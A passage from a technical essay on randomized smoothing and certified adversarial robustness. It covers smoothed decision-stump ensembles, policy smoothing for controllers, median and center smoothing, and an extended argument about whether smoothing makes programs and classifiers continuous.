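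*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) computes the vote of a smoothed ensemble exactly, without sampling. This is easy for one stump, because a noisy input passes its test with probability Φ((xⱼ − v)/σ). An ensemble of 500 stumps on different features has 2⁵⁰⁰ possible combinations of outcomes, too many to enumerate, but its answer depends only on the sum of the stumps' outputs. The method therefore takes one feature at a time and records the probability of each possible sum so far. It rounds the outputs to multiples of 0.01, which leaves at most 50,001 possible sums for 500 stumps. Stumps that test the same feature depend on the same noise, so the method first combines them into a single step function of that feature.

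Suppose three stumps test x₁, x₂ and x₃, each returning 1 if its coordinate is positive and 0 otherwise. The classifier predicts class 1 if at least two stumps return 1. At x = (1, 1, −0.5) with σ = 1, the stumps return 1 with probabilities 0.841, 0.841 and 0.309. After the first two stumps, the sum is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.025, 0.267 and 0.708. The third adds 1 with probability 0.309, so the final sum is at least 2 with probability 0.708 + 0.267 × 0.309 = 0.790. The certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.790), or about 0.81.

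Like smooth interpretation, this method passes a distribution through the branches and merges paths along the way. Merging causes no error here because the remaining stumps test features that neither path has used, so two paths with the same sum so far have the same distribution of final sums.

The table compares certified accuracy with that of an earlier method by Wang and colleagues, which bounds the worst effect an attack can have on an unsmoothed ensemble.

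| Task | Radius | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 0.8 | 63.4% | 96.3% |
| Two kinds of shoe | 0.4 | 51.5% | 84.5% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.7 | 60.6% | 82.5% |

Accuracy without an attack also rose from 86.3 to 96.3 percent for the digits 2 and 6. Some of the gain comes from better training, since the two methods used different ensembles.

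Certifying about 2,000 pictures of the digits 2 and 6 took 1.2 seconds in total. Because there is no sampling error, the smoothed ensemble never has to abstain and its radius isn't capped at 3.8σ. For the digits 1 and 5, the average certified radius was 33 percent larger than when it was estimated from 100,000 samples. Average radius is a fair measure here because both figures describe the same classifier.

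Like a neural network, an ensemble has to learn from noisy data. On the breast cancer records with σ = 1, an ensemble trained on clean data was right 26 percent of the time after smoothing, compared with 99 percent for one trained on random noisy copies. Horváth and colleagues replace the random copies with exact probabilities. If a patient's value is 1.5 and the threshold is 1, the patient counts as 0.69 of a case above the threshold and 0.31 of a case below it. Each side's output is the share of its weighted cases that belong to class 1. This raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 75 to 86 percent.

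Adding Gaussian noise to a category such as a person's occupation makes no sense. Horváth and colleagues leave categories unsmoothed and calculate the most that changing each one could shift the sum. To guard against an attacker who can change two categories, they add the two largest shifts to the distribution before computing the vote. They tested this on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 from eight categories and six numbers. At a radius of 0.75 standard deviations for the numbers, certified accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 63 percent if the attacker could not change any categories. It fell to 47 percent if the attacker could change any one category and to 29 percent if the attacker could change any two. A model that ignored the categories reached 27 percent.

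The method extends to a single decision tree, because each leaf covers a box of inputs and the probability that the noisy input lands in a given box is easy to calculate. It can't handle arbitrary ensembles of trees or most ordinary programs. If two trees both test x₁ and x₂, for example, their outputs depend on each other, so one can't process the features separately and add up the results.

### Controllers that act on noisy readings

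Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every reading before the controller acts on it. They call this policy smoothing, because a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The controller runs only once per step, so the method takes almost no extra time, and it takes only actions that the original controller could take. The average is over complete runs of the task.

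The guarantee concerns the total reward, a score for the whole run. Suppose the controller reaches some target score with probability p when nobody interferes. If an attacker alters the readings by a total of B, the probability is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

B is the square root of the sum of the squared changes an attack makes over all steps. If a thermostat keeps a room comfortable all day with probability 0.99, with noise of σ = 1 degree on each reading, an attack with B = 1 can't reduce that probability below Φ(2.33 − 1) = 0.91. Such an attack could change one reading by 1 degree or 100 readings by 0.1 degrees each.

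The formula is the same as for a classifier, but it needed a new proof. An attacker who watches the controller's actions can infer something about the noise in earlier readings and use it to choose the next false reading. The noisy readings then no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues work backwards from the last step. Once the earlier readings are fixed, only the size of the remaining attack matters, not its direction, so they can move it all to an earlier step without weakening it in the worst case. Repeating this puts the attacker's whole budget into one number in the first reading. The worst possible controller compares that number with a threshold, and its entire score depends on the result, so the worst case is again a program with one branch.

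Earlier methods tried to guarantee that each action would stay the same, and gave no useful result if even one could change. Policy smoothing allows actions to change as long as the score stays high enough. In the video game Pong, for example, a player's moves matter much less when the ball is far away.

Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks, using 10,000 runs to estimate the guaranteed average score for each. A round of Pong took about half a second to simulate, so the runs for that game took a little over an hour. In Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the smoothed controller's guaranteed score under any attack of a given size was higher than an ordinary controller's actual score under one particular attack of that size. The smoothed controllers also did much better under a real attack than the guarantee required. The guarantee may have been loose, or the attack may have been weak.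 Attacks on a smoothed controller are harder to design because the controller acts on a single random draw instead of an average that the attacker could calculate.

The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has 21 points. The guarantee has to allow for tasks in which one false reading ruins everything that follows, but losing a point in Pong has little effect on the next round. To disrupt every round, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The noise would have to grow at the same rate to protect against this attack, and the controller can't play with that much noise. For the same reason, a budget of B = 1 allows a change of 0.1 degrees to each of 100 thermostat readings, but only 0.01 degrees to each of 10,000.

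*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses optimisation to calculate a lower bound on the average score directly, whereas Kumar and colleagues derive the bound from the distribution of scores.

### Medians for numerical outputs

When outputs have no known limits, *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the median of the noisy outputs instead of the average. Whether an output falls below a given number is a yes-or-no question, so the usual bound on vote shares applies. The median at any input within a distance ε of x therefore lies between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the noisy outputs at x. For ε = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles.

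The average and the median behave differently for the program that returns 10,000,000 when x > 5 and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1, the average is 2.9 at x = 0 and 317 at x = 1. The median is 0 at both points, and the percentile rule guarantees that it stays 0 for any move from x = 0 shorter than 5.

The squaring loop has an infinite average but a finite median. At x = 4.5, the median is 2³², the same as the original output. But the guarantee is very loose. With σ = 1, if the input moves by up to 1, the median is only guaranteed to stay between 65,536 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

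Chiang and colleagues point out that a median is always an output the original function can produce, so a program that returns only 0 or 1 still does so after smoothing. The median can therefore also keep the original's jumps. For the one-branch program, the median equals the original output at every x, so a search would have no slope to follow.

When a program returns several numbers, taking the median of each one separately can produce a combination that the program itself would never return. For example, a program might control three valves and always open exactly one. If each valve is open in a third of the noisy runs, the median for every valve is "closed", and the combined command opens none of them.

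Chiang and colleagues applied the median to object detectors, which draw boxes around objects in a picture and label them. They treated each box as five numbers, four for its edges and one for its label. The number and order of the boxes can vary, so they grouped the boxes by label and position and sorted them before taking medians.

They used 2,000 noisy copies of each picture, with σ = 0.25, and certified against changes of length up to 0.36. At that distance, the percentiles are 7.5 and 92.5, so an object that the detector misses in more than 7.5 percent of the noisy copies can't be certified. With a denoiser, smoothing lowered the detector's average precision, which measures both how many objects it finds and how many of its boxes are right, from 49 to 32 percent, and the certified average precision was only 4 percent. Without a denoiser, the smoothed and certified values were 9 and 0.4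 percent. An actual attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1 percentage points, so the true robustness is probably much better than the guarantee. But running a detector 2,000 times per picture is impractical for most uses.

### Boxes, pictures and features

In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) treat each output as a whole. Their method works for any kind of output, such as boxes or generated pictures, that has a suitable distance measure. The smoothed output is the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. An outlier hardly affects this center, so the outputs don't need a bounded range.

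The guarantee requires a radius R such that the ball of radius R around the original answer contains more than half of the noisy outputs for every permitted change to the input. After an attack, the new answer is the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs, and that ball's radius is at most R. The two balls must share an output, which is within R of both centers, so the answer moves by at most 2R. By the bound on vote shares, if the attack can be as large as σ, R must be large enough for the first ball to contain at least 84 percent of the noisy outputs at the original input.

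Finding the smallest ball can be very hard, so the method picks the sampled output with the lowest median distance to the others. The ball around that output may be up to twice as large as necessary, which weakens the guarantee to 3R. But the answer is always an output of the original program, so in the valve example exactly one valve would open. If a second sample doesn't confirm that the ball holds enough outputs, the method abstains.

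Kumar and Goldstein tested a face detector on 50 pictures. For attacks of up to 0.5, with σ set to half the size of the attack, at least half of the pictures had a guaranteed overlap of 80 percent between the boxes before and after the attack. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Across their experiments, each input took one to three minutes.

Xia and colleagues average earlier in the system, on an encoder's features. They scale each list of features to length 1, which bounds their values, and later stages can still use the average. Only the encoder has to process the noisy copies, while the rest of the system runs once on the averaged features. To make the features more stable without retraining the encoder, they add a small denoiser before it and a small correcting network after it. The guarantee extends to the final answer when the system chooses by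 cosine similarity, as when it matches pictures to captions. A chatbot that writes picture descriptions doesn't choose this way, so the guarantee covers only its features. For written answers, Xia and colleagues mention a 2025 approach that sorts them into classes such as harmful and harmless, so that votes can be counted across noisy runs.

### Locks, checksums and switches

Smoothing is no use for a program that is meant to distinguish neighbouring inputs. Suppose a lock opens only for the code 4821, and we add noise to the number typed and round the result to a whole number. With σ = 1, the right code stays unchanged only 38 percent of the time, so the majority vote never opens the lock. With σ = 0.5, it stays unchanged 68 percent of the time and the lock works as before. The certified radius is then 0.24, which is useless because the nearest other code is 1 away. A radius above 1 would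 be worse because 4820 and 4822 would also open the lock.

A checksum has the same problem. Suppose a list of 16 whole numbers is valid only if their sum is a multiple of 10, a rule that catches many typing errors. With rounded noise of σ = 0.5 on each number, a valid list passes about 18 percent of the time, and a list with one number off by 1 passes about 16 percent of the time. So a majority vote rejects both lists, and their averages are almost equal.

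Averaging the outputs of an on/off heater controller can give a value that the heater can't carry out directly. Suppose the controller outputs 1 (on) below 20 degrees and 0 (off) otherwise. At 19.5 degrees with σ = 1, the average is 0.69. We can treat this as a share of time and run the heater for about 41 minutes of each hour, which works because a room warms slowly. It would not work for a gearbox, because spending half the time in first gear and half in third is not the same as driving in second.

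Policy smoothing keeps the heater on for roughly the same share of the time without any calculation, because the heater is on after 69 percent of the noisy readings. But with one reading a minute and the room steady at 19.5 degrees, the heater would switch on or off about 26 times an hour. Many thermostats use separate on and off thresholds to avoid rapid switching. A vote at each reading would also avoid it, but smoothing this controller would then have no benefit, because the vote always gives the same answer as the original program.

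Averaging can also produce a valid command that is dangerous. If a car can avoid an obstacle by steering 30 degrees left or right, and the noisy runs are evenly split between the two, the average command sends the car straight into the obstacle. A vote or a median picks one side, but when the two are nearly tied, a tiny change in the next reading can reverse the choice.

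## Whether smoothing supplies continuity

Parnas complained that software is hard to trust because its functions are not continuous. Averaging a bounded function over Gaussian noise produces a second function that is continuous, but leaves the original unchanged. Whether anyone benefits from that continuity therefore depends on which of the two functions they run. If the output is a label, even the smoothed version still jumps between labels.

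### Which function goes into service

Randomized smoothing keeps σ fixed. Someone who certifies a classifier at σ = 0.5 also answers queries by voting at σ = 0.5, so the guarantee applies to the function in use. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that treated a network's stability under random noise as a sign that the network itself resists attacks. They use that stability to build a new classifier, and the guarantee doesn't cover the base classifier. The base classifier may have an adversarial example 0.01 away from an input where the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.5.

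Smooth interpretation lowers σ towards zero and then returns the original program. As σ falls, the upper bound on the smoothed program's slope grows without limit, so the guarantee is lost as the smoothed program approaches the one the engineer will install. If the search sets a thermostat's switch-off threshold to 20 degrees, the heater still switches off abruptly at 20.

Tuning can remove a jump if the height of the jump depends on a parameter. The program

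`if x > 0 then x else c`

jumps at zero unless c = 0. If the specification penalises the jump, a search will push c towards 0. But then the continuity comes from the specification, and any other search that found c = 0 would produce the same program. Fermat's safety guarantees don't come from smoothing either, but from the unsmoothed proof at the end.

An engineer could instead stop at σ = 0.5 and install the smoothed program, provided its outputs can sensibly be averaged. The smoothed program may still have jumps, because parameter synthesis adds noise to the constants, not to the sensor readings. For example, in `if x > 3 then a else b`, suppose x is a reading and the search tunes a and b. With noise on a and b, the average output is still a when x is above 3 and b when it is below, so the jump at x = 3 remains at every noise level.

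### A label has to jump somewhere

A smoothed classifier's vote shares vary continuously with the input, but its label, the class with the largest share, can still jump. Suppose it labels one picture a panda and another a gibbon. The label of an equal blend of the two must differ from at least one of these labels, so we can keep a half of the line between the pictures whose ends have different labels and discard the other half. After 30 such steps, the two remaining pictures are about a billion times closer together than the first two were, and they still have different labels. If we keep halving, the segments shrink to a single point, where the label is discontinuous.

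*Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023) gives a more general version of this argument. It calls a classifier with discrete labels stable if every input has a neighbourhood in which the label doesn't change. With two labels, a stable classifier would divide the input space into two regions, neither of which contains its boundary points. A connected space, meaning one that is all in one piece, can't be divided that way. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove the same result for inputs that fill a box, where a classifier is continuous only if it gives every input the same label. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that the Lipschitz constant is ill-defined for discrete outputs, and uses a different measure of stability for classifiers.

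Stored pictures have whole-number colour values, so they don't form a connected space, and every classifier of them is continuous in the same trivial sense as DeMillo and Lipton's smooth models of software. But if we turn the panda into the gibbon by changing one colour value by one step at a time, two successive pictures must get different labels. Those two pictures differ in a single value, by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

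Where the smoothed classifier's answer changes, the two leading classes have equal shares, so the formula for the certified radius gives zero. Cohen and colleagues leave the smoothed classifier undefined at such ties. The radius can never exceed the distance to the nearest change of answer, so it must shrink as an input approaches the boundary.

The jumps are a problem for attackers too. Salman and colleagues describe searching directly for adversarial examples of the smoothed label as somewhat ill-behaved, because taking the most common class removes the slope. They attack the average scores instead because these still have a slope, which is also why an engineer tunes a smoothed error.

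*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that no classifier of real-valued inputs with more than one answer is robust at every input, however small the required distance. Its conclusion that robustness cannot be certified is true of a single certificate for the whole classifier, but a certificate from randomized smoothing covers one input and its surroundings. The two results are compatible because inputs near a boundary get tiny certified radii.

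A classifier can avoid the problem by withholding answers near the boundaries. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra class, meaning "can't certify", to a network with a known limit on how fast the score for each class can change. For a chosen distance r, the network gives an answer only if the leading score would stay ahead even if it fell as far as it can within r while every other score rose as far as it can. Any two inputs that get different answers under this rule are more than 2r apart. On handwritten digits with r = 1.58, the network gave a correct, certified answer for 63 percent of pictures.

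A smoothed classifier can follow the same rule by answering only when its certified radius is at least r, although each certificate then has a small chance of being wrong. For the one-branch program with a = 2 and r = 0.5, the answer would be 0 below 1.5 and 1 above 2.5, with no answer in between. This replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with two jumps, each between an answer and no answer. That is an improvement if a person can deal with the unanswered cases, but it doesn't help a controller that has to act on every reading.

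*Buridan's Principle* (2016) makes the related claim that no physical device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously. The name comes from the story of an ass that starves because it can't choose between two piles of hay. If the ass's later position depends continuously on where it starts, then for any length of time, some range of starting positions must leave it undecided for at least that long.

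Sampling votes raises a similar difficulty. At an error rate of 0.001, distinguishing a share of 50.1 percent from an even split takes roughly 2.4 million votes, and distinguishing 50.01 percent takes a hundred times as many. At an exact tie, no number is enough. The certification procedure stops after a fixed number of votes, so it must be able to abstain.

### A program whose answers smoothing doesn't change

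The program

`floor(x) mod 2`

rounds x down to a whole number and returns 0 if the result is even and 1 if it is odd. It jumps at every whole number. At x = 0.5, in the middle of a cell, the nearest jump is 0.5 away on either side.

If we treat this program as a classifier and smooth it, the answers stay the same. The noise is symmetric, so the vote is tied at every whole number, and inside each cell the cell's own class always leads. The true distance from x = 0.5 to the nearest change of answer is therefore 0.5 for every σ, but the certified radius isn't:

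| σ | Share of the vote for 0 at x = 0.5 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.99994% | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 95.4% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.01 |

With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy leaves the cell only if the noise exceeds two standard deviations. With σ = 1, the copies scatter over several cells with alternating answers, and the vote is almost even. The table uses exact vote shares. With 100,000 sampled votes instead, the radius at σ = 0.1 couldn't exceed 0.38, and at σ = 1 the procedure would abstain about three times in four.

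More noise makes the vote shares smoother but less informative. At σ = 1, the average output of this program stays between 0.495 and 0.505 for every x, and its slope never exceeds 0.015. This function is continuous, but it contains almost no information about the program, and it is so flat that a search would have little slope to follow.

The theorem behind the certified radius holds even for a base classifier that answers at random. If the classifier chooses between two classes with equal probability, each gets half of the vote and the radius is zero, so the guarantee is valid but useless. Cohen and colleagues consider it crucial that the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, because it is unclear what regularity conditions modern networks meet, if any. But a useful radius still requires a base classifier that keeps giving the same answer under noise. They describe their method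 as turning the unsolved problem of resisting attacks into ordinary supervised learning, where the task is to classify noisy pictures correctly.

Salman and colleagues' results support this view. On CIFAR-10, they raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43 to 58 percent using the same theorem, certification procedure and network design. They attribute the improvement to better base classifiers.

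### What a smoothed value implies about the original

A low smoothed error does tell us something about the original program. Suppose the program's output f is an error and is never negative. If f(x + ε) is at least t with probability p, those runs alone contribute at least pt to the average g(x). Therefore

P(f(x + ε) ≥ t) ≤ g(x)/t,

which is Markov's inequality. If a thermostat has a smoothed error of 2 with σ = 0.5 degrees, random drift of that size in its thresholds produces an error of 20 or more at most 10 percent of the time.

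This is useful to someone who expects the parameters to drift after installation, though at the tiny σ where the search ends, it covers only tiny drifts. It gives no information about the error at x itself, which is one reason Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama score each candidate on the original program before keeping it.

The smoothed average also doesn't show what a program returns on an input that somebody chooses. Suppose a program returns 100 for inputs between 0.01 and 0.011, and 0 for all others. At x = 0 with σ = 1, the average is about 0.04, so at most 0.04 percent of noisy runs return 100. But someone who wants the program to return 100 only has to move the input by a little over 0.01.

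Even if failures are rare under noise, almost every noisy input can be close to one that fails. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if 1 percent of noisy inputs cause a failure, at least half of all noisy inputs lie within 2.33σ of one that does. That distance is short for a photograph with 150,528 colour values, which the noise itself moves by about 388σ.

We can bound how often a program fails after an attacker changes its input, provided that fresh noise is added after the change. If the program fails on 5 percent of noisy copies of x, the lemma about Φ⁻¹ implies that it fails on at most 26 percent after an attacker moves x by a distance of σ. This bound applies only while the program runs with noise on its inputs, as in randomized smoothing, so it no longer holds once the engineer removes the noise.

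### Proving that the original has no jump

Some programs with branches are already continuous, and it may be possible to prove a Lipschitz bound for them without smoothing them. Chaudhuri, Gulwani and colleagues built a tool that does this (*Proving Programs Robust*, 2011). They call K-Lipschitz programs K-robust, and let K depend on the size of the input, such as the length of a list, but not on its values.

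Their main theorem is that a program is K-robust exactly when it is continuous and each of its paths, taken separately, is K-robust. The absolute value program meets both conditions with K = 1. Both paths of the one-branch program are constant and therefore K-robust, but the program is not continuous. A program that returns x² for positive x and x otherwise is continuous, but its x² path is not K-robust for any K, because x² gets steeper without limit.

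(The theorem needs a condition that the paper leaves out, which is that the permitted inputs have no gaps. Suppose x must lie between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and the program returns 100 if x > 1.5 and 0 otherwise. It is continuous on the permitted inputs and constant on each path, but moving x from 1 to 2 changes the output by 100.)

To bound the slopes, the tool keeps a table of how strongly each variable can depend on each input. At a branch, it takes the larger value from the two sides. One of the paper's examples is

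`if x ≤ y then z := −2x + y else z := 3y + x`

The tool records that z changes at most 2 times as fast as x and at most 3 times as fast as y. These limits are correct for each path, but the output jumps between paths, from −1 at x = y = 1 to about 4 just across the boundary. The slope bounds therefore limit the overall change in output only if the program is separately proved continuous.

Chaudhuri and colleagues verified four sorting algorithms, two for finding shortest routes, two for connecting a network with the smallest total link length, and one for packing a knapsack. Each verification took under 1.5 seconds, though they had to rewrite some programs by hand. They also proved that shortest distances in a network with N links are N-robust, so if each link's length in a 1,000-link network changes by up to 0.01, no shortest distance changes by more than 10.

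The tool can also fail to prove something true, as it did with the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which computes the same shortest distances by another method. In a car transmission controller, it found one output robust and the other not, and the paper says that the second output is discontinuous. But the printed code sets that output to 1,000 whenever the gear is 3 or higher, and the gear is always 3 or 4, so the output is constant. The condition may have been meant to select only gear 4, which would make the output discontinuous.

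A successful proof covers the program as the engineer will run it, at every permitted input, with no added noise, vote counting or error rate. It does assume exact real arithmetic, as the theorem for smoothed classifiers does. The one-branch program has no Lipschitz bound to prove. Smoothing can still produce a Lipschitz function from such a program, but that function differs from the one the program computes.

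Other researchers have since extended this kind of analysis, which also applies to neural networks because they are a kind of program. Zhou and colleagues divide the methods for bounding a network's slope into those that scale to large networks but can give wrong bounds and those that are reliable but don't scale. They place their own method in the second group. Randomized smoothing avoids this choice for large networks by providing guarantees for the smoothed function instead of the original.

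### The best case for each answer

The best argument that smoothing supplies continuity relies on defining a classifier as continuous at an input if its label stays the same within some distance of that input. Most classifiers already have this property at almost every input, and the one-branch program lacks it only at x = a, but the distance is usually unknown because it is very hard to compute for a large network. Randomized smoothing provides such a distance for the deployed classifier. Parnas worried about hidden surprises, and a certified radius of 0.5 rules out any change of label within that distance. If the system uses the averaged scores themselves, its output is continuous in the full sense, with a known limit on the slope.

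The strongest argument that smoothing does not supply continuity is that neither method removes the jumps from the system people finally use. Smooth interpretation returns the original program, and a smoothed classifier still changes its answer abruptly at its decision boundaries. The certified radius depends on how consistent the base classifier's answers already were under noise. For the alternating program, smoothing changed none of the answers, and too much noise made a true distance of 0.5 look like 0.01.

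Smoothing does not make labels or tuned programs continuous. But smoothing a classifier can add robustness as well as measure stability that was already there. In the earlier example of a classifier with a thin strip of wrong answers, the vote removed the strip. The smoothed classifier is more robust there than the original, and anyone who installs the original instead gets the strip back.
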